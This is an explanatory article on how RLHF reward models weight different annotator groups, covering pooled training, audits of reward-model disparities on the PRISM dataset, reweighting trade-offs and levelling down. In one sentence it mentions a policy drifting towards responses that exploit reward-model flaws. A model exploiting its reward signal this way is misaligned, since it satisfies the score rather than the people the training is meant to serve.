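# Who loses when reward models give more weight to underrepresented annotator groups

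## Annotator groups, preference data and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adjust a language model to what people want. Annotators, usually paid, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

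Annotators differ in age, religion, country and taste, but the standard procedure uses a single reward model to represent them all. An annotator group is a set of annotators who share a recorded trait, such as age or religion, or an inferred pattern of preferences. Some groups have few members among the annotators, and some lose out because the rest outvote them. Researchers have proposed many ways to give such groups more influence, and each raises the question of who loses as a result. The answer depends on how much influence each group starts with, which ordinary training determines without anyone choosing it.

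### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses written by people. Writing these responses is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there may be no single right answer. In the second stage, people therefore compare models' responses instead of writing their own. In one example, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second, longer answer, which added one record to the data, consisting of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

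To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses and r for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

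When two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the higher-scored response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 95% of the time when it leads by three. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model is normally a language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising this loss over N comparisons, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

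$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

A comparison adds little to the loss when the reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, and a lot when it scores the rejected one higher.

In the last stage, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over possible responses. Chasing the score alone tends to go wrong, because the reward model has flaws and the policy drifts towards responses that exploit them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, with a strength τ that they choose. The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form:

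$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The last formula relates each score to the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response, so developers can put that ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score. DPO still assumes that each response has one score for everybody, so it also has the effects of pooling described next.

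### How pooling gives groups their weight

The loss does not account for which annotator made each comparison. As Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all annotators as if they shared one underlying set of preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes fitting a reward model to pooled judgments as typical practice.

Sorting the terms of the sum by group shows what pooling does. If group g supplies N_g of the N comparisons, and L_g is the average loss on that group's comparisons, then

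$$L = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\, L_g.$$

A group that supplies 5% of the comparisons gets 5% of the weight in training the reward model. Each comparison counts equally, so an annotator who labels ten times as many pairs as a colleague has ten times the influence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that unweighted data are not neutral, because combining annotations into one reward signal already involves an implicit weighting. It adds that part of the problem arises earlier, when developers select annotators and write their instructions.

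*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer responses with nuanced caveats. If every annotator is consistent and supplies equally many comparisons, the reward model fits the pooled frequency of 60% with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With τ set to 0.1 and a starting model that produces both kinds of response equally often, the trained policy gives users the direct response about 98% of the time, although only 60% of annotators prefer it. If the annotators who prefer caveats had supplied 60% of the comparisons, the policy would give the response with caveats about 98% of the time, whatever the users wanted.

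However, a reward model trained on pooled data fits an average of choice frequencies, so a united group can outweigh a larger, divided one. Suppose 60% of the annotators choose response A over response B 55% of the time, while the other 40% choose A 10% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A in 37% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks B higher. Its ranking matches 90% of the smaller group's choices and 45% of the larger group's.

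Giving one group more weight can harm others only if the groups want different things. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The team also trained models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and the resulting models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, so an average for "women" or "conservatives" hides a good deal of dissent.

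### Underrepresented, outnumbered or badly served

Writers on this subject often use "minority" for three different conditions. An underrepresented group has a smaller share of the annotators than of the population the system serves. A statistical minority makes up less than half of that population, however well developers sample it. The worst-served group is the one whose preferences the current model satisfies least, whatever its size. (How to measure satisfaction is a matter of its own; here it means agreement with the group's choices.)

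A group can meet any one of these conditions without the others:

- **Underrepresented only.** Women make up 60% of a service's users and 45% of its annotators, and on the prompts in question women and men choose alike. Women are scarce among the annotators, but they are a majority of the users and the model serves them as well as it serves men.
- **Statistical minority only.** Take the united 40% from the example above, and let the annotators mirror the population. The group is outnumbered, yet it has its full share of the annotators and the model agrees with 90% of its choices.
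- **Worst-served only.** The divided 60% in the same example are a majority with their full share of the annotators, and the model agrees with only 45% of their choices.

The language model underlying a reward model can also cause it to serve some users badly, whatever preference data is collected later. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma by scoring every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a reward model on each family with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". In the team's own training runs, the difference shrank with more data and took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close. Other researchers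 had trained a pair of models by a somewhat different method, and a striking gap remained between those after more than 630,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues scored words and did not study groups of people, but it is fair to infer that users who care more for community than for personal freedom could fare badly under a Llama-based reward model even when many of the annotators share their priorities.

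Weighting annotators to match the population can help an underrepresented group, but not a minority that already has its proportional share of annotators. Disadvantages can also compound each other. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that an existing method for protecting the worst-served group performs poorly when that group is also a minority.

### The PRISM dataset

Studying how reward models treat different annotator groups requires preference data that record who made each choice, and most datasets lack that information. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected it for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which much of the research on annotator groups now relies on. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, employment, marital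 status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and location, and what they thought an AI system should be like.

The participants then talked with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on anything at all, two on something that touched their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Researchers can derive pairwise comparisons from the ratings, so four responses with different ratings give six pairs.

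PRISM's limits apply to every study built on it. Its British and American samples roughly match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but they make up a large share of the full sample. All participants speak English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. Participants also chose their own topics, so lower agreement between a reward model and one group may be partly due to what that group talked about.

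Kirk and colleagues used the data for an early test of how changing who decides affects different groups. They drew panels of participants, let each panel pick its favourite of the 21 models by average rating, and checked how the rest of the population rated that choice. A panel of 100 white Americans appeared to do better for the US population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but non-white Americans did worse under it. The experiment involved choosing between finished models, not training one, but it gives good reason to distrust studies that report only an average.

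### An audit of nine reward models

The widest check of how reward models treat different groups comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, published in the Findings of the conference EMNLP. They took nine openly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine attributes from the PRISM survey. For every pair of responses that a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model put the two in the same order. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs for which this holds. The agreement disparity for an attribute is the highest group rate minus the lowest:

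$$\Delta_{\text{agreement}} = \max_{s,\,s'} \,|\alpha(s) - \alpha(s')|,$$

where α(s) is the agreement rate of group s. If a model agreed with 66% of the choices of one religious group and 56% of another's, and all other religious groups fell in between, the disparity by religion would be 10 points.

The table gives the smallest and largest disparity across the nine models, the number of people in the smallest group compared, and the number of models for which the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

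| Attribute | Disparity (points) | People in smallest group | Models without a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 8 | 0 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 43 | 1 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 21 | 2 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 3 | 7 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 95 | 1 of 9 |
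| Employment status | 1.3–5.3 | 43 | 1 of 9 |

These gaps are between the best-matched and worst-matched groups, and most people fall between the two. The gap also grows by chance alone when an attribute has many groups and some are tiny. The comparison has ten religious groups, including groups of three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, against 711 non-religious participants. It has only three gender groups. This probably explains part of the contrast between 16.1 points and 0.8. The results for location seem more reliable, since the smallest group there has 43 people and the differences are significant for eight of the nine models. However, the significance test treats each pair of responses as a separate observation, though one person supplies many of them, and this makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

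Li and colleagues also observe that larger models tend to be fairer, but caution that the models also differ in training data. On religion, however, the largest model has the widest gap of all, 16.1 points.

In a further test, the researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the voice of a member of each group, then looked at how reward models scored the answers. On the religion axis, non-religious voices scored highest and Buddhist and folk-religious voices lowest. Non-religious people are a minority of the world's population, so a group can evidently be a statistical minority and still score well. A group with few participants in PRISM can also score well. Only 57 participants live in Asia, home to more than half of humanity, yet Asian voices scored third highest of ten locations. However, the reward models were trained on other data, and the researchers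 suspect that many of the annotators for those data were Asian. The test is also weaker evidence than the agreement rates because language models imitated the groups' members.

The team's method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), fine-tunes a reward model to give nearly equal scores to answers written in the voices of different groups, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. It cut the average disparity from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one small model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another, but scores on a standard reward-model benchmark fell by 3 to 11 points. Agreement also dropped slightly for some groups that the models had matched well, often majorities.

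### A second audit with a different yardstick

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked a similar question of seven other reward models and got a partly different answer. She mainly used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 groups, alongside PRISM. She had each reward model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages. She then measured how closely these matched the percentages of a group's members who chose each answer, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

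On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. The level of agreement depended more on the choice of reward model than on membership of any group. On OpinionQA, however, the order of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. Southerners with less formal education were the best matched, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes were near the bottom.

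Both audits find uneven treatment by religion, but they differ on education. Li and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences, while Elle found less-educated respondents among the best matched. This is partly because they use different measures. Li and colleagues measure agreement on pairs, which depends only on which response scores higher. Elle compares full distributions of opinion, so a reward model that scores the answers almost equally will match any group whose members are divided. A high value on Elle's measure therefore does not show that the model would rank responses as the group wants.

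Elle also tried a simple remedy, telling reward models in the prompt whose views to reflect. This had almost no effect across three phrasings, and most models matched the target groups better without the instruction.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a later study of 27 reward models, examined five in depth and found that the direction of social bias differed between models. The model that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. The groups that lose may therefore vary between reward models, and developers who want to know which groups their own model serves badly will have to measure it, preferably in more than one way.

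## What it means for a group to lose, and whether one must

A developer who finds that a reward model serves some group badly can retrain it with more weight on that group's comparisons. Whether another group then loses depends on the baseline used to judge the new model.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the current model. A group loses against it if the retrained model satisfies the group less, and users would notice this kind of loss. But the current weights depend on who happened to sign up as annotators, so a group can lose against this baseline by losing influence that nobody decided to give it. Another baseline is the population-weighted model, in which each group's weight equals its share of the population the system serves. A third is the group's own best model, which developers would get by training on that group's preferences alone.

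Suppose a majority forms 70% of the population but supplied 90% of the comparisons. The developer reduces the majority's weight to 70% by multiplying the training loss on each of its comparisons by 7/9 and the loss on everyone else's by 3. If the groups disagree often enough, the majority is worse off than under the model trained without reweighting. It loses nothing relative to the population-weighted model, because that is the model it now has. Relative to the model that would suit it best, it was already slightly worse off, and reweighting widens the gap. The claim that reweighting hurts the majority therefore means little unless it specifies the baseline.

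The baselines also separate two complaints that a minority might make. An underrepresented group can complain that it does worse than it would under the population-weighted model. A minority that already has its full share of the annotators can complain only that the population-weighted model is far from its own best one. Giving that minority still more weight makes the majority lose against the population-weighted model too.

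### A jump on one prompt, a slope over many

How much the majority loses depends on how the reward model's rankings respond to weight. Consider one prompt with two responses, A and B. An 80% majority prefers A with probability 0.7, and a 20% minority prefers it with probability 0.1. Satisfaction again means agreement with a group's choices, which ignores how strongly people feel. If the minority has weight w, pooled support for A is

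$$P(A \succ B) = 0.7(1-w) + 0.1w = 0.7 - 0.6w.$$

At w = 0.2, support for A is 0.58, so the reward model ranks A first. Support falls below one half once the minority's weight passes one third, which happens when the developer counts each minority comparison more than twice. Counting them 1.9 times doesn't change the ranking, but counting them 2.1 times puts B first. Majority agreement then drops from 0.7 to 0.3, while minority agreement rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The minority gains twice as many points as the majority loses, but the majority is four times as large, so agreement across the whole population falls from 58% to 42%.

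Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point to the same discontinuity in majority rule in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When voters are split between two directions, the outcome must switch completely as one camp passes 50%. Hollender and Kraiczy note that in many applications one may prefer to interpolate between the two.

The trained policy does change continuously as the minority's weight rises, though often steeply. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, the policy gives A 96% of the time when the minority's weight is 20%, 69% of the time at 30% and 17% at 40%. With τ at 1, it gives A 58%, 52% and 46% of the time at those weights. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that many developers replace a split among annotators with the majority's verdict before training.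 That brings back the full jump, because training then treats 58% support the same as unanimous support.

Over many prompts, the jumps happen at different weights and the average becomes a slope. Suppose the minority chooses the majority's favourite response 10% of the time on every prompt. The majority is nearly split on some prompts and united on others, with its support for its favourite spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A prompt with 55% support changes hands once the minority's weight passes 11%, and a prompt with 95% support only at 53%. Averaging over all prompts gives:

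| Minority's weight | Prompts where its choice ranks first | Majority agreement | Minority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 74.6% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 73.0% | 26.0% |
| 30% | 34% | 69.1% | 37.4% |
| 40% | 53% | 60.8% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 43.0% | 74.0% |

Correcting the majority's oversampled share from 90% to 70% moves the minority from the 10% row to the 30% row. Compared with the current model, the majority loses 5.5 points of agreement and the minority gains 20.3. That leaves the majority 5.9 points short of the 75% agreement it would get from its own best model, and the minority 52.6 points short of the 90% it would get from its own.

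The majority also loses more for each point the minority gains as the correction grows. Between 10% and 20%, the majority loses 1.6 points and the minority gains 8.9. Between 40% and 50%, the majority loses 17.8 and the minority gains 21.3. Under these assumptions, modest corrections take little from the majority because the first prompts to switch to the minority's preference are those on which the majority was almost evenly divided. Larger corrections take more because they also switch prompts that the majority agrees on.

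### The argument that someone must lose

In the example, every gain for the minority makes the majority worse off. More generally, a gain for an underrepresented group must make some other group worse off if three premises hold: one policy serves everyone, groups want different answers to the same prompts, and the current policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no available change would help one group without hurting another.

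The conclusion depends mainly on the efficiency premise. The other two premises give reasons to believe it, since a single policy can't satisfy conflicting wishes on the same prompt. The conclusion covers only losses relative to the current model. The losing group could be another minority, and the loss could be any size.

### Separate models for separate groups

Groups need not share a single policy if developers can train a model for each one. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) shows how a majority and a minority can each reach their highest accuracy when each has its own classifier. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends this to cases where nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Its method divides people into groups and trains a classifier for each. It aims for every group to prefer its own classifier to the others, in which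 case fairness need not reduce accuracy.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues tried the same approach on reward models in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). They simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. They then used an algorithm to cluster the raters by the responses they had chosen, and trained a small reward model for each cluster. Accuracy was higher than with a single pooled model for all three groups, rising from 56.2% to 63.5%, from 41.2% to 68.8% and from 40.3% to 73.1%.

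No group lost, but the test was an easy one. The pooled model was right only 46.9% of the time overall, worse than a coin toss, so every group had plenty of room to gain. The paper also calls one group the majority, although all three were the same size. The experiment therefore shows that separate models can remove a conflict over style, but not what would happen to a real majority that a pooled model already serves well.

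Separate models aren't always possible or desirable. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to keep a single policy. The system may be unable to tell which type of user it is serving, and sometimes a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A chatbot that told each group what it liked to hear about vaccines would raise satisfaction but misinform some of its users. Limits on dangerous help also shouldn't depend on the user's taste, because they protect other people. Some outputs, such as a notice to a whole town, must be the same for everyone. Individual reward models are also expensive to train and store, as Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, and a small group's model would have little data to learn from. A group that supplied 5% of 10,000 comparisons would have only 500.

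So personalisation works best for tone, length and format, where one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It doesn't remove the conflict between groups when the purpose is to have one rule for everyone.

### Prompts on which groups agree

On some prompts, the groups prefer the same answer, and neither loses when the weights change. If 90% of the majority's choices and 60% of the minority's go to response A, then pooled support for A lies between 60% and 90% whatever the weights, so A always ranks first.

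People who disagree about a topic still agree on many comparisons. For *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy used data from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a question for deliberation. The reported error rates imply that all five people agreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs of statements. Random choices would have produced unanimous agreement on about 6%.

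Prompts on which the groups agree lower the average loss. If the groups in the table above clashed on only one prompt in five and agreed on the rest, the correction from 90% to 70% would make the majority lose 1.1 points on average instead of 5.5, and the minority would gain 4.1 instead of 20.3. The loss and gain on the disputed prompts would be the same as before. A small average loss may therefore mean that reweighting does little harm, or only that the test contained few prompts on which the groups disagree.

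### When a reward model overrules everybody

The current policy is efficient in one sense. The pooled loss is a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) point out in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* that minimising such a sum gives a Pareto efficient model under mild conditions. This means that if training finds the minimum, no other model of the same kind has a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another.

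But people care about which response ranks first, not about training loss, and the premise can fail for rankings. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model can rank response A above response B even when every annotator prefers B. Their proof concerns linear rewards, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. This resembles the last layer of a real reward model, which combines features computed by the rest of the network. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of features, with their own weights. The result holds for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

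A version of their construction needs only two features. Response a has the values (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). One camp, with 60% of the annotators, values both features equally and ranks a above b above c. The other camp wants as little of the first feature as possible and ranks the responses in reverse. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero.

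Now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b have slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c, called c′, also has slightly less of the first feature, but it has more of the second by twice that amount. The first camp prefers c′ to c because it gains more on one feature than it loses on the other. The second camp prefers c′ because it has less of the first feature. The reward model still puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, so it scores c above c′ and overrules everybody. If it valued both features equally, it would rank c′ above c and leave every other pair as it was. Both camps would gain and nobody would lose. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the published proof, and they note that one can correct it and still establish the theorem.)

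Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the feature weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, any large difference in score incurs a large loss on some of their labels, so training keeps the weights small. Pairs whose features differ a lot, or in a common direction, have more influence on how this limited weight is divided among the features. As a result, a small difference that everyone cares about can get the wrong sign.

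The failure depends on the reward model being limited in the scores it can give. According to Halpern and colleagues, a model that can give each response any score and has unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If everyone prefers c′ to c and each annotator's choices are consistent, c′ has the higher Borda score, so the model cannot rank c above c′.

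Real reward models lie between these extremes. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. A polynomial of degree d requires d² + d + 2, which is 112 for degree ten. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, but nobody has proved this.

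Developers can't solve this by replacing annotators' choices with majority verdicts. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that depends only on which response the majority prefers can also overrule a unanimous preference. They propose a different rule, which builds the ranking from the top down. At each position it picks the response that wins the most majority contests, among those that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy would keep ordinary training and change the data. They proved that linear rewards respect unanimous preferences when the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences have the same length. Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect more to cover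 the directions evenly.

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given. Their method allows a small correction to each response's linear score, and the corrected scores must respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as are mutually consistent. It then searches for feature weights that need little correction and get few pairs wrong without it. The final reward model uses only those weights, because the corrections for new responses are unknown. On 500 of the deliberation questions, an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, and the new method reversed 0.44%. When majority preferences were also counted, the rates were 17.51% and 1.39%. These rates measure how well each reward reproduced the preferences in the data, which is easier than predicting new ones.

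The results show that current models need not be efficient, but in this dataset little can be gained without making someone worse off. Raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs, so the ordinary model overruled everybody on about 0.6% of all pairs. Correcting the other reversals pleases a majority but displeases somebody else. Hollender and Kraiczy also observe that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. Two or three groups, each represented by its typical preference, will agree more often than thousands of individuals, so the proofs matter more for groups.

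A more ordinary reason to doubt that current models are efficient is that some are worse than others. Elle, whose audit found such differences, suspects that more capable models could match people's opinions better. A developer with a poor reward model may be able to help nearly everyone by replacing it. Once developers have made the easy improvements, the argument that someone must lose is much harder to reject.

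### Transfers and levelling down

In the single-prompt example, the majority's loss is a transfer, because the same change of ranking produces the minority's gain, and one can't undo the loss and keep the gain. Other losses, called levelling down, close a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, count a loss as levelling down if it does not contribute to any improvement for the disadvantaged group.

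They illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first relabel some uncertain Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. A gap remains when further relabelling of this kind would cause too many errors. The developers could close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. The two groups' detection rates would then match, but more white patients would go without follow-up care and no Black patient would be better off.

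This result can occur without anyone intending it, because many fairness rules require equal rates without specifying how high they should be. A developer who wants the most accurate system that satisfies such a rule will lose the least accuracy by changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups, raising the rate in one and lowering it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced the pattern with standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits. They also note that reports often give only the difference between groups, which conceals that one group's results got worse.

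The same could happen in reward modelling. Suppose a reward model agrees with 80% of one group's choices and 60% of another's. Retraining might change these figures to 72% and 70%, or to 62% and 60%. The gap is two points either way, but in the second case the worse-served group has gained nothing. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models under a constraint of this type, which limits the difference between groups but doesn't set the level for either. The training loss still favours accurate models, which discourages needless losses of accuracy. In a test of the method on employment data, one measure of the gap fell from 0.037 to 0.007 while overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 0.889 against 0.877. That is encouraging, but one group's accuracy can fall while overall accuracy holds steady.

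Tanji and colleagues found such waste in simple models trained on employment data with a penalty for unfairness. They compared the models' losses for men and women with the best achievable combinations. The models fell clearly short, so developers could have improved results for one sex without worsening them for the other.

The clearest measurement from a deployed system comes from advertising. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adopted a system that evens out which demographic groups see housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) compared 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system on for one ad in each pair and off for the other. The system evened out delivery, but it also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average. The researchers also tested an ad for a hair product, which they expected Meta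 to show mainly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both of the groups compared saw the ad less when the system was on. Splitting the same budget equally among four groups, with a separate campaign for each, usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for even delivery.

One way to avoid levelling down is to set targets for each group's level instead of for the gaps between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate that every group must reach, which gives developers no reason to hold back a group that is already above it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) analyses systems that accept or reject people, as lenders do. In its analysis, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas putting more weight on equality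 can. But each group there has its own threshold, so accepting more people from one group doesn't require accepting fewer from another. Experiments have confirmed that when everyone shares one reward model, improving results for the worst-served group can still leave the majority worse off.

A stricter safeguard would forbid any loss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would have without any fairness requirement. This prevents leveling down the better-off group. But if the rule were applied to a single reward model, with the current model as the baseline, it would also block every transfer between groups, and the majority that supplied 90% of the comparisons would keep the advantage it got from oversampling.

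## Weighting annotators to match a population

The factors of 7/9 and 3, which cut the oversampled majority's influence from 90% to 70%, are importance weights. Each is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Pollsters have long used such weights to correct surveys that reach too many people from some groups and too few from others. On average, the weighted loss is the same as if the developer had sampled annotators in proportion to the population.

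### From shares to weights

Post-stratification applies this rule to groups that don't overlap. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) gives the example of a sample of four women and six men representing a population that is half female. Each woman gets a weight of 0.125 and each man 0.083, so the weights for each sex add up to one half.

When weighting uses several attributes, each combination of categories is a separate cell. Seven attributes with four categories each give 16,384 cells, more than ten times the number of people in PRISM. If a cell has people in the population but no annotators, no annotator's weight can be raised to represent them, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that post-stratification then fails.

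Raking avoids this by matching one attribute at a time. Suppose a developer has 100 annotators: 10 religious women, 30 non-religious women, 10 religious men and 50 non-religious men. The target population is half female and 40% religious. The developer first scales the women up and the men down until each sex counts for half, then scales by religion until religious annotators count for 40%. The second step pushes the women's share to 52.4%, so the developer corrects for sex again, which leaves the religious share at 39.7%. Further rounds bring both shares as close to their targets as the developer likes. But *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) points out that raking ignores interactions between attributes. The weighted sample can have the right shares of women and religious people but still too few religious women.

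People who do paid annotation may think differently from others of their age, sex and region. No set of weights can correct that difference, and giving these annotators extra weight only multiplies it. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting helps to the extent that the chosen attributes predict what people prefer. Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups, which suggests that these attributes often predict preferences poorly.

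Developers can also choose weights that don't match the population. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes three ways to combine the answers of demographic groups. For groups of 80%, 15% and 5%, proportional weights keep those shares and equal weights give each group a third. Inverse weights, proportional to one minus a group's share, give them 10%, 42.5% and 47.5%. Only proportional weights produce the population-weighted model. The other two schemes give the majority less influence than its size would justify.

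### What weighting costs in precision

Weights make an average more representative but also noisier, because a few people come to stand for many. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula assumes that annotators answer independently and that their answers vary by the same amount.

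Suppose a developer wants 900 majority annotators and 100 minority annotators to have equal influence as groups. Each majority annotator gets a weight of 1 and each minority annotator a weight of 9. The weights add up to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so the effective sample size is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360. The 1,000 annotators therefore provide only as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error is two thirds larger than if all 1,000 had equal weights.

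About 90% of the remaining noise comes from the 100 minority annotators. Recruiting 100 more majority annotators would raise the effective sample size only to 364, while recruiting 100 more from the minority would raise it to 655. This loss of precision therefore differs from the majority's loss of influence. Recruiting more minority annotators can remove most of it, and until then it can harm any group, because a noisier reward model can also misjudge prompts on which the groups agree.

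Raking sometimes produces very large weights, and Arletti and colleagues mention trimming them as a remedy. Barratt and colleagues build limits into the calculation, for example by keeping each annotator's weight between half and twice the equal share. Limiting large weights improves precision but reduces the underrepresented group's influence. If the minority makes up 30% of the population, matching that share exactly gives the thousand annotators an effective sample size of 692. Capping the minority's weight at 2 raises the effective sample size to 900, but the minority then counts for 20% instead of 30%.

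### Votes against strength of preference

Even perfect population weights only count comparisons, and a comparison records which response someone prefers without recording how much they care. Suppose 80% of people favour response A by 0.5 reward units and 20% favour B by 4. According to the Bradley-Terry model, the majority choose A 62.2% of the time and the minority choose it 1.8% of the time. With every group at its population share, pooled support for A is

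$$P(A \succ B) = 0.8\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.2\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.502.$$

The reward model narrowly ranks A first, but B has the higher average reward, since 0.2 × 4 exceeds 0.8 × 0.5 by 0.4.

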